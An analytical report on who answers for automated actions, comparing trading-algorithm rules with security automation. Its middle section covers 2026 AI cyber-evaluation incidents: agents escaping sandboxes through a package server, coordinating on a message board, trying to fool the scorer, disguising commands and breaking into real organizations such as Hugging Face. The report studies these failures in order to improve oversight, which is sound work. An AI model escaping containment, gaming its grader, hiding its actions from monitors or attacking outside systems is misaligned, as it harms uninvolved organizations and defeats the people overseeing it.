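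Since January 2017, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has required anyone "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of a trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as a securities trader. The same applies to anyone who supervises that work from day to day. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* gives the goal as ensuring that each firm has at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code. A head trader who designs a strategy and the lead developer who directs the programming must both register, but a junior developer on the team generally doesn't have to.

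If a firm uses an off-the-shelf algorithm without changing it, the person who monitors its performance must still be a registered trader. A similar rule in security would require a company that turns on Microsoft Defender to have someone qualified to judge the results.

FINRA's rule would probably have covered the people in charge of Knight's router, because it applies to routers that split orders. It probably would not have covered the technician who missed the eighth server, because FINRA does not count integrating an algorithm into a firm's infrastructure, or testing its connections, as design or development. This exclusion is reasonable, since an exam on trading rules would not teach a technician to deploy code correctly, and having a second technician check the work would have been more useful.

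### What the EU and the UK require

The EU's rules come closer to the three functions. The first chapter of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, *General organisational requirements* (2016), requires "clear lines of accountability" for developing, deploying and updating trading algorithms. A person designated by senior management must authorize each deployment or substantial update. The firm must record when each material change to the software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

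Before deployment, the firm must set limits, including on the price, value and number of orders. It must also set how many times a strategy can run before the system shuts it off until a designated employee switches it back on. If Knight's router had stopped after 10,000 trades, Power Peg would have run for about seven seconds.

The regulation splits review among several people. The trader in charge of the algorithm monitors it live, as does a risk-control function that doesn't report to the trader. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Every year the risk managers write a report on the algorithms and how the firm approves them. Internal audit, if the firm has one, checks the report before senior management approves it. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to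 challenge the people who run the algorithms.

In a recital to the same regulation, the European Commission says the arrangement should reduce dependency on a single person or unit. This conflicts slightly with Zeltser's single accountable person, who both grants a permission and judges its results. An organization can follow both approaches if one person authorizes the program and a different person can stop it.

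ESMA's briefing, which is not binding, settles some questions that also arise in security:

- A program still counts as algorithmic trading if a person approves the order but a computer chose its price, size or timing. By the same reasoning, an analyst's approval of each lockout would not excuse the company from having someone answer for the playbook that proposes them.

- Small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A SOC manager who lowers a threshold from 90 to 88, and later to 86 and 84, may never make a change large enough to seem worth reviewing.

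- A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. By that standard, Microsoft's customers should not need a support case to turn off attack disruption.

The UK has retained the EU regulation and added a requirement to certify the individuals responsible. Under the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), approving the deployment of a trading algorithm is a *certification function*, meaning that the firm must certify that whoever does it is fit for the job. This includes approving amendments and new combinations of algorithms. The firm must also certify anyone who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of an algorithm, or who decides whether it still complies with the rules.

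The FCA also addresses the common problem of senior managers signing whatever a junior colleague has already signed. If the firm's procedures don't require the senior manager to review the decision in detail, both people count as having approved it. Under a similar rule for security, the engineer who examined a playbook and the head of security who merely countersigned it would both be answerable for it.

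The FCA's guidance also states that a firm may have deployed an algorithm even if the algorithm is not currently generating orders, provided it can. If Knight had been subject to this guidance, it could not have argued that Power Peg was no longer deployed just because nobody had used it since 2003.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, sets further expectations for them in *Testing and deployment*. It expects a team that did not write the code to test it, and it expects separate approval for any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version. Microsoft has added new containment actions to attack disruption, which would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

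| Rule | Enabling | Parameters | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule (US) | No named approver for each program | The broker sets thresholds, and software blocks orders beyond them | The firm reviews its controls every year, and the chief executive certifies them |
| FINRA registration (US) | A registered trader directs the design and any significant change, but the rule creates no separate approval | No separate role | A registered trader monitors performance |
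| Regulation 2017/589 (EU) | A designated person authorizes deployment and substantial updates | The firm sets limits before deployment; a designated employee restarts a program that has reached its execution limit | The trader and an independent risk function monitor; risk managers report every year |
| Certification function (UK) | A certified person approves deployment and amendments | No separate role | Certified people manage monitoring and decide whether the algorithm complies |

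In the parameters column, responsibility is least often assigned to a particular person. Regulators are strict about the limits but mostly let firms decide who sets them. Zeltser's matrix has the same gap. Having someone responsible for the limits would have been useful at Knight, where the $2 million limit was not connected to the router.

The British role may change. BVRLA's *FCA confirms SMCR certification regime update* explains that since 10 July 2026 firms no longer have to certify the same person for several overlapping functions. The law firm HFW reports that the government also intends to remove the certification regime from the main financial services statute, because some of the wider regime's requirements cost more than they achieve. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) adds that the FCA expects to consult on further changes later this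 year. These changes are a warning for anyone designing a similar scheme for security, which could also produce certificates that few people read.

### Whether the rules changed anything

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined the checks that European firms make before orders reach the market, and found that most firms had built them into their trading and risk management. But the ways firms implemented and governed these checks were "often divergent and not always robust".

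A British review reached a similar conclusion. *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* (Kirui, 2025) reports that the FCA looked at ten trading firms and found progress since its 2018 review, but also weaknesses in testing, deployment, surveillance and the expertise of compliance staff. Larger firms tended to produce fuller self-assessments than smaller ones, which often left gaps. The sample was small, and a regulator's finding that a control exists is weaker evidence than a fall in errors would be.

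ESMA's review followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022, caused by a mistake at Citigroup's London brokerage. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold about $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Citigroup's controls worked better than Knight's, since they blocked more than half of the order, but they should have blocked all of it.

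The case is also a good argument against relying on per-action approval. A person entered this order and dismissed a warning about it, and the system let the trader do so without reading the whole warning. A firm limit on order size would have been more reliable than the trader's attention.

It is therefore hard to say how much safer the rules have made trading. They have given regulators a basis for penalties and made it much easier to find out who approved what. Knight's case shows that a firm can have annual reviews and a signed certificate and still lack the control it needs.

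### Where the comparison breaks down

Knight could have stopped the damage from growing by disconnecting its router. Its customers would have had to trade elsewhere for a morning, and the firm would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, but every minute of delay made its position worse. Stopping a misbehaving trading program is usually the right decision, but it can disrupt the market, where other traders may depend on the program's offers to buy and sell. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut a program down without causing such disorder.

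Stopping a defense during an attack can be much worse than letting it continue. Suppose software at the invented company isolates 30 laptops in ten minutes. The SOC manager can't immediately tell whether a detection rule has failed or an intruder has reached 30 machines. If she switches the automation off and reconnects all the laptops, she may give an intruder access to them again.

She needs one control that stops new isolations and another that releases machines. Using the first would return isolation to L2, with the drawback that new isolations would have to wait for an analyst. The 30 laptops could stay isolated while someone checks them, starting with those that people need most urgently. In security, the kind of instructions that Knight lacked would have to cover when to keep the automation running as well as when to stop it.

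Automatic limits also work differently when there is an opponent. When a trading program reaches its limit, it shuts off and the firm loses some business. But if an intruder knows that a company's security software can lock only ten accounts an hour, he can trigger ten lockouts with wrong passwords and then use an eleventh account, which the software can no longer lock. The company should keep the cap, but when the software reaches it, it should page an analyst and pass the remaining cases to her.

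Errors are easier to count in trading, too. Every trade has a price and a record at the exchange, so Knight could measure its loss to the dollar. A SOC may never learn whether an isolation stopped a real attack, or whether an attack it missed is still going on. An annual review of containment would therefore rest on weaker evidence than one of trading, and a certificate based on it would provide less assurance.

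The other big difference is who bears the losses from mistakes. Knight's error pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported, so its owners had a strong reason to want better controls. The error also affected some outsiders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, and some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

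When security software makes a mistake, the harm may fall mostly on people who had no say in its limits. The payroll clerk's employer loses little if she is locked out for three hours, but 2,000 employees may get their pay late. If the software blocks an internet address that a supplier shares with dozens of other businesses, those businesses may not know whom to call. None of this harm would appear in the company's accounts, so whoever reviews the blocks needs a way to hear from the people they affect, such as a published contact who can lift a block at any hour.

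## AI security tests that reached outside organizations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents in security tests broke into unconnected organizations that did not know about the tests. By contrast, when security software blocks the wrong address, the company that runs it can at least look for the harm among its own staff and suppliers.

AI companies run these tests to find out how well a new model can attack computers, so they can decide what safeguards it needs before release. In a common format called *capture the flag*, the tester tells an agent, a model with tools for running commands, to break into a practice machine and bring back a hidden piece of data. The tester usually switches off the filters that would block an attack, since they would hide what the model can do. The tester's permission covers a whole class of action, attacking the practice targets, which can involve hundreds of individual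 steps by the agent.

That permission is safe only if the agent cannot reach any other target. Guessing a password works the same way on a practice server as on a real company's, and the agent may not be able to tell the two servers apart. The parameter function is therefore mostly deciding which systems the agent can reach and configuring the network to block the rest. Testers do this with a *sandbox*, a closed environment that normally has no route to the internet.

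### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own infrastructure broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the test, ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal server. They used that server as a message board and as a route to the internet.

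METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the test's automated scorer.

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop this:

- 26 May. Agents doing training tasks reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access.

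- 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

- 5 July. The package server had gone down under the agents' activity. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and replaced it with a repaired version.

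- 7 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

- 11 to 13 July. Using credentials that other people had exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, agents ran commands in its production systems and copied four private code repositories.

- 16 to 20 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July it told Hugging Face.

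OpenAI gave notice nine days after the first breach, and by then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI as a company held all three functions, since it authorized the test, isolated it and watched it. But its report does not name the role that approved the runs, who received the advice of 27 June, or who decided to restart on 7 July. The people responsible for review found the right evidence, but it did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response soon enough. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet according to OpenAI those leaders were still unaware of it on 5 and 6 July.

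An agent ordered to attack machines will scan networks, so the alert could have looked like a normal part of the test, which helps explain the advice not to stop. A better rule would stop the test when an agent contacts any system off the target list, however ordinary the technique. The responders had already seen the agents using the package server to move around.

The choice of tasks also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, and some may be impossible. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Checking that each task has a solution is therefore part of setting the limits, though it looks more like quality control.

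METR's investigation does little to establish who decided what at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it knows of no important removals beyond those it marks. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its planned remedies. The only detailed account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July is therefore OpenAI's own.

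METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. This is a problem for anyone who reviews such tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but neither organization explains whether they do. Reviewers would benefit from comparing the agent's transcript with network logs that the agent cannot write to.

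### Breaches at an outside evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations in a total of six runs. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises involving an environment built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI companies. Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access.

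In four of the runs, the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used. In the sixth run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

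The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Anthropic started its review on Thursday, 23 July, and halted all its cyber tests that day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents. On Monday it notified Irregular and two of the affected organizations, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the April incident went undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

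*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a comparison of the year's incidents, cites a September Reuters report on a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of a Claude model. Anthropic found it only after examining sessions that the first review had left out.

Checking a sample was unlikely to catch these errors. Before July, Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on samples of transcripts after the tests were over. A reviewer who read one run in ten, the rate at which the invented company audits its lockouts, would have had a 47 percent chance of drawing at least one of the six bad runs and a 10 percent chance of drawing the one with the malicious package. Sampling is a reasonable way to find frequent errors that do limited harm, but a poor way to find one that occurs once in 23,000 runs and reaches an outside organization's database.

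The same environment caused problems for other companies. In a statement on outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website with the same name as a test's fictional target. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. A spokesperson told the BBC that it was the "exact same" issue, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

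Google's case became public last, in September. Google has published no technical report, so Raftari relies on Reuters and the Guardian. In May, during a test by Irregular, Google's Gemini model guessed one password and used publicly available credentials to enter the systems of three organizations. Google says that Gemini treated the sites as part of the test and stopped in all three instances, and that the organizations were notified. The Guardian reported that Google did not announce the incident at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. That judgment may be correct, but Google was assessing its own model's conduct.

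| Test | When the agents acted | When the tester or developer found out | When those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | OpenAI gives no date | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August |
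| Google's model at Irregular | May | Irregular describes a notification in late July | Google says it happened; date unclear |

Meta is missing from the table because its case is known mainly through the press, and the order of events is less clear.

### Who should have checked the connection

Anthropic decided to have its models tested without their usual safeguards, and its prompt described the situation to them. Irregular, the outside evaluator, designed the scenario, chose the fictional name and supplied the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that both firms could have examined the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This does not establish who was supposed to make sure that the environment had no internet connection before the test began.

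Anthropic explains the open connection in two ways. It attributes the false prompt to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but it also describes a "misconfiguration" that neither firm knew about, which would be a different failure. If the firms misunderstood each other, Irregular might have left the connection on for realism while Anthropic assumed it was off, and a written agreement would have exposed the difference. A misconfiguration would mean that both firms wanted the connection off, and only a network test would have revealed that it was on. Anthropic doesn't describe what each firm believed.

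In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that it made internet access available unintentionally and attributes the choice of the fictional company's name to "human oversight." Irregular normally checks that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but this website was obscure and the check missed it. The firm says laboratories typically want results from thousands of simulations or more within 48 to 72 hours. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring software is of limited help because it flags most of the attacks the agents are supposed to carry out.

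Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. The accounts may differ only in emphasis, since Irregular's post concentrates on the scenario with the unlucky name. The Record notes that the post did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular wrote that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". At that point OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced incidents, but Google's did not become public until some weeks later.

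There are good reasons to make the evaluator responsible for isolation, since it controls the network and a laboratory can't easily inspect a setup it did not build. The case for the laboratory is that it knows best what its model can do and chose to remove the safeguards. It also profits from releasing the model, so it should bear the cost of testing it safely. Anthropic takes something like this second view, writing that it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own alone. That attitude is helpful for improving its procedures, but even if Irregular shared it, each firm could still assume that the other had checked the connection.

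The two responsibilities can be separated. The evaluator could be responsible for the boundary, and the laboratory could refuse to start until it had seen proof that the boundary worked. A simple test could provide that proof. A program inside the sandbox that tried to open a well-known website would have revealed Irregular's open connection within seconds. Either firm should be able to stop the run. The laboratory can usually do so by cutting off access to its model, without touching the evaluator's network.

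Deliberately deciding to give agents internet access is not enough to keep them contained either, as a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI gave agents access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It identified the practice networks and some off-limits systems, but did not tell the agents how they could use the rest of the internet. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory then used real outside accounts and services without permission. OpenAI reports that the test began on 25 July and that AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, after which AISI contained it within about an hour. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August. Because AISI had knowingly enabled internet access and was monitoring the test, the problem lasted three days instead of three months, but the limits were still too vague.

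### Four named roles

Raftari, who teaches or works at Walsh College in Michigan, proposes that every high-risk test have four people with separate duties:

- A *program owner* at the laboratory is accountable for the test.

- An *environment owner* at the evaluator is responsible for the place where it runs.

- A *security lead* checks that the isolation works and has the authority to stop the test.

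- An *incident lead* handles notification, evidence and repairs if something goes wrong.

A small team can combine the roles if it writes down the duties and who must contact whom. Before the test, the owners sign a record that lists the model, the approved targets, the tools and credentials, the network routes, the time limit and the conditions for stopping. They also test the boundary themselves. Software then compares each consequential action with the record, and nobody has to approve routine commands one by one. Raftari warns that naming a responsible person on a form is worthless if that person cannot see what is happening, has no time to act or has no working way to stop the run.

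In the terms of the payroll lockout, the program owner holds the enabling function, and the signed record sets the parameters. The proposal would have helped with some of the summer's failures much more than others:

| Failure | What a named role could have done | What needed a technical fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test continued after 27 June | The security lead could have stopped it, if a written condition required her to | An automatic halt on contact with unlisted systems |
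| OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July | The security lead could have demanded an attempt to break the repaired server first | A network block that did not depend on the package server |
| Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package server | Very little | Several independent barriers |
| Irregular's environment had an open connection | The environment owner or security lead could have tested it | No outside connections by default |
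| A fictional name matched a real website | The environment owner could have searched for it again before each run | The same default, which would have made the match harmless |
| Nobody noticed the April breach until July | Probably nothing | Live monitoring of every run |

In the last row's case, there would have been no incident for an incident lead to manage. Raftari's record must include how much of the test a person or system is monitoring, but none of the four is specifically assigned to examine runs that raised no alarm. The payroll company understands review to mean this job, which also needs to be assigned to someone.

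The proposal also doesn't specify which company employs the security lead, who has the power to stop the test. The laboratory appoints the program owner and the evaluator appoints the environment owner, but the security lead could come from either. That omission would have been awkward at Irregular, where it was unclear who had to check the isolation. One solution is for each company to appoint a security lead, with a rule that either can stop the test alone and both must agree to restart it.

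A named lead might have made the same decision as the on-call staff at OpenAI. She would have seen the same scanning, known that scanning was part of the test, and perhaps had researchers waiting for results. To decide differently, she would have needed a stop condition written before that pressure began.

Raftari says the scheme is untested and suggests experiments that could refute it, including one to measure whether fixed stop conditions and central command shorten the time from detection to containment. The scheme could fail if it produced too many false alarms, or if its restrictions made the tests too artificial to measure what a model could do. Evaluators with three days to deliver results would also be tempted to sign the record without testing anything.

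### What the companies changed

OpenAI's report commits the company to several changes in how it monitors and stops tests. Monitoring software now reads the agents' reasoning and actions in more of its tests, and severe alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if no one answers the page.

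OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after its software finds a problem, so a pause could take about an hour to start. That would have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to go from one compromised server program to administrator control over several groups of machines. It would have been too slow for the malicious package at Irregular, which did its harm within an hour. Testers can measure whether a person could have intervened in time for each kind of action, and if not, software has to block the action before it happens.

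Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor for the most obvious cases, in which a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without internet access by default and to monitor every run. It asks evaluators to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet access, because that claim may be false.

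People may still make bad decisions after being alerted. Anthropic found that human reviewers in its training program had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings about flawed exercises as false positives, and the exercises stayed in use too long. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly the models could behave. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, to see what a model does in the position Claude was in at Irregular.

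Irregular says it has added safeguards, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, and Irregular considers realism important for certain tests.

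The changes to named responsibilities are more modest. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must join the response to an incident and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing tests, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. These are the right decisions to assign, but OpenAI's report doesn't yet assign any of them to a role. On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside evaluators on scope, isolation and stop conditions. Anthropic's practices don't name an accountable person at either the laboratory or the evaluator. They say the sandbox's configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but not which of the two must verify it.

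Filling that gap would take little work. Sophos requires its customers to name contacts. A laboratory could similarly withhold access to its model until the evaluator names the person who tested the connection that day and gives the laboratory's security lead a number to call at night.

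## What official guidance and law require

Four official texts are especially relevant to a company that lets software disable accounts or isolate machines: a draft from the US standards agency NIST, joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, and two EU laws, the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive. The NIST draft and the joint guidance are only advisory, and the AI Act's duties on human oversight do not apply yet. NIS2 already binds many organizations, but it covers their security as a whole and has no specific rule for automated actions.

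### Who answers under NIST's draft profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that organizations use to plan and assess their security. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts the list to AI. It covers 106 outcomes under the headings Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. For each outcome, it proposes separate priorities, from 1 (most urgent) to 3, for securing an organization's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defense ("Defend") and resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart").

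The draft uses "AI" in the broadest sense, and its examples of AI techniques include rules of thumb written by people, so the simple playbook that locked out the payroll clerk could count as AI.

The entries on roles are under Govern. GV.RR-02 is the most direct: "A human is assigned responsibility for the actions of an AI system." In the Defend column for that entry, organizations should define and assign responsibility for AI-driven defense actions, such as automated blocking. Under GV.RR-01, they should identify the leaders who approve and oversee such actions. Both entries have priority 1 for defense. Under GV.RR-03, which has priority 2, the people who manage AI systems need enough authority and money to do so.

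The Secure column gives only priority 3 to GV.RR-02, under which organizations should decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. A company might therefore name someone accountable for an agent that blocks traffic long before it does so for one that pays invoices. Megas and colleagues stress that priority 3 does not mean low priority, but a busy security team may well interpret it as low.

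A further entry, GV.OV-01, calls for regular reviews of whether AI-driven defense reduces false positives without missing more attacks. Another, GV.OV-03, suggests measuring precision, recall (the share of real attacks that the software caught) and how often people override the software.

Suppose the security software at the payroll clerk's employer disables 50 accounts in a quarter. Thieves had taken over 40 of them, and the software missed another 40 stolen accounts, so its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 50 percent. If the help desk restores all ten wrongly disabled accounts, the override rate is 20 percent. But if four of the ten owners are on leave and never complain, it restores only six and the rate falls to 12 percent, although the software made just as many mistakes.

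The entries match the three functions unevenly:

| Function | Entries in the draft | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | GV.RR-01: leaders approve and oversee defense actions | Whether they approve each class of action, and when the approval lapses |
| Parameter | GV.OC-05: confidence thresholds and human checks; GV.PO-01: rules and guardrails for defense actions | Who chooses the thresholds, the excluded machines and the maximum numbers |
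| Review | GV.OV-01 and GV.OV-03: outcomes, precision, recall and overrides | Who does the review, and what result should change the permission |

The biggest gap is in who sets the parameters, as it is in the financial rules that name roles for automated trading. GV.OC-05 describes confidence thresholds as a sign of whether an AI output is reliable enough to act on, but does not specify who should choose the threshold. A company could name a responsible person, identify the leader who approved lockouts and still use the product's default threshold.

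A company could expect the person named under GV.RR-02 to cover whatever the other entries leave out. That would work in a small firm, but in a larger one she may be responsible for a threshold that an engineer on another team can change without telling her. The company would then also have to give her control of that threshold.

The draft also gives little guidance on suppliers. Its entry for GV.SC-02, which covers how an organization divides security roles with its suppliers and customers, adds nothing to standard practice when the defense uses AI. Yet dividing those roles was the hard part with Microsoft Defender and Sophos. Another entry advises buyers to require vendors to disclose what a model covers and how the vendor will help in an incident.

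### Agents, comments and a new name

The profile is voluntary, and Megas and colleagues warn that it may change significantly before it is final. The National Law Review article *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) still recommends that businesses start comparing their AI policies and incident plans with it. Assigning an owner to each automated action now is sensible because it takes little effort and is unlikely to conflict with a later draft.

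At a NIST workshop on the draft in January 2026, participants asked for more examples involving AI agents, but also for guidelines that were not too specific, since the technology changes quickly. This may partly explain why the draft does not address who sets a threshold. According to NIST, participants regarded a *human in the loop* as the current standard for AI accountability, but how to manage accountability for outcomes remained an open question.

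If that standard requires a person to approve each action, it rules out the 3 a.m. lockout. But the participants may have meant a supervisor who can halt the software.

The workshop and the public comment period produced more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session on 5 May, sets out three ways to cover agents: a separate section, additions to every outcome, or additions only where agents make a real difference. NIST prefers the last, partly because it keeps the profile's structure and does not give one type of AI too much weight.

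The essay also lists topics NIST might add, several of which would fill gaps in the draft. Under these additions, organizations would set permitted levels of autonomy, define which actions need a person's approval, limit transactions, and periodically review what each agent may do. They would also test an agent after an incident before letting it act alone again. OpenAI could have applied that last rule before it resumed its tests on 7 July. The essay doesn't specify who would choose the limits.

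The slides for the May session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), include a mock-up of an entry in which AI agents watch for misused credentials and then automatically cancel login tokens, lock accounts or restrict access. This is very close to the payroll lockout. The accompanying consideration is only "High degree of autonomy in applying defense measures". It sets no limit on that autonomy and names no role responsible for it. The mock-up illustrates an option NIST does not prefer, adding agents to every outcome, so the wording may never appear in a published draft.

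*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, August 2026) again lists governance among the main challenges. NIST still plans an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI", and gives the status as reviewing comments. The December document keeps its old title.

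NIST is working on two related projects that deal more directly with how systems are configured. One applies its existing catalog of security controls to AI and will include a volume on agents. NIST plans to publish the series in 2026 and early 2027. The other project covers how to give agents their own identities, linked to the people who delegated authority to them. NIST warns that it is harder to prove who did what when agents use human credentials. The payroll playbook would avoid this problem if it no longer ran under an analyst's login.

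### Six agencies on who owns an agent

In the week before that May session, Australia's cyber security center and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued more cautious advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The two American agencies behind it are the National Security Agency, which announced it on 30 April as a cybersecurity information sheet (NSA, 2026), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which followed on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, so a ten-line lockout rule is outside its main scope.

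The agencies recommend that organizations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and clearly assign responsibility for errors. They do not specify a post, such as the chief information security officer, or require an individual's name. They are concerned that when several agents each handle part of a task, the logs may be too fragmented for anyone to work out which component caused a mistake. If organizations named an owner in advance, people harmed by the mistake would know whom to ask while engineers were still looking for the cause.

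The agencies are firmer about who decides when an action needs approval. They assign that decision to "system designers or operators", never to the agent. Because the guidance says "or", a vendor can still decide for its customer, as Microsoft does by turning on attack disruption by default.

Some of the agencies' advice improves on the Security Autonomy Matrix. They advise reviewers to pay particular attention to actions that a person refused, which Zeltser's sample row might leave out. They also recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, whereas the matrix leaves demotion to the accountable person.

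The agencies' other advice is difficult to apply to containment. They want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. They give system resets and deletion of critical records as examples, but do not mention isolating a machine. By their tests of impact, likelihood and reversibility, an agent could probably isolate an office laptop without approval, but not a server that runs a factory.

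The guidance also recommends that an agent stop and call a person when it is uncertain. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but an agent that waits to isolate an infected laptop leaves the intruder connected. Someone therefore has to decide, for each group of machines, whether isolating a machine wrongly or too late would do more harm.

Official US advice can be confusing. Two US agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk work, while NIST's mock-up gives agents a high degree of autonomy to lock accounts. The two are compatible if briefly locking out an ordinary employee counts as low-risk, though it may not when the employee is a payroll clerk on the night before payday.

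### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain the most detailed official rules on human oversight. They apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*, and they divide duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. The right measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

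These requirements do not generally call for a person to approve every action. The Act makes one special case of remote biometric identification systems, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Software in other high-risk systems could act immediately within set limits, provided that somebody could detect a mistake, reverse it and stop the system.

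Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

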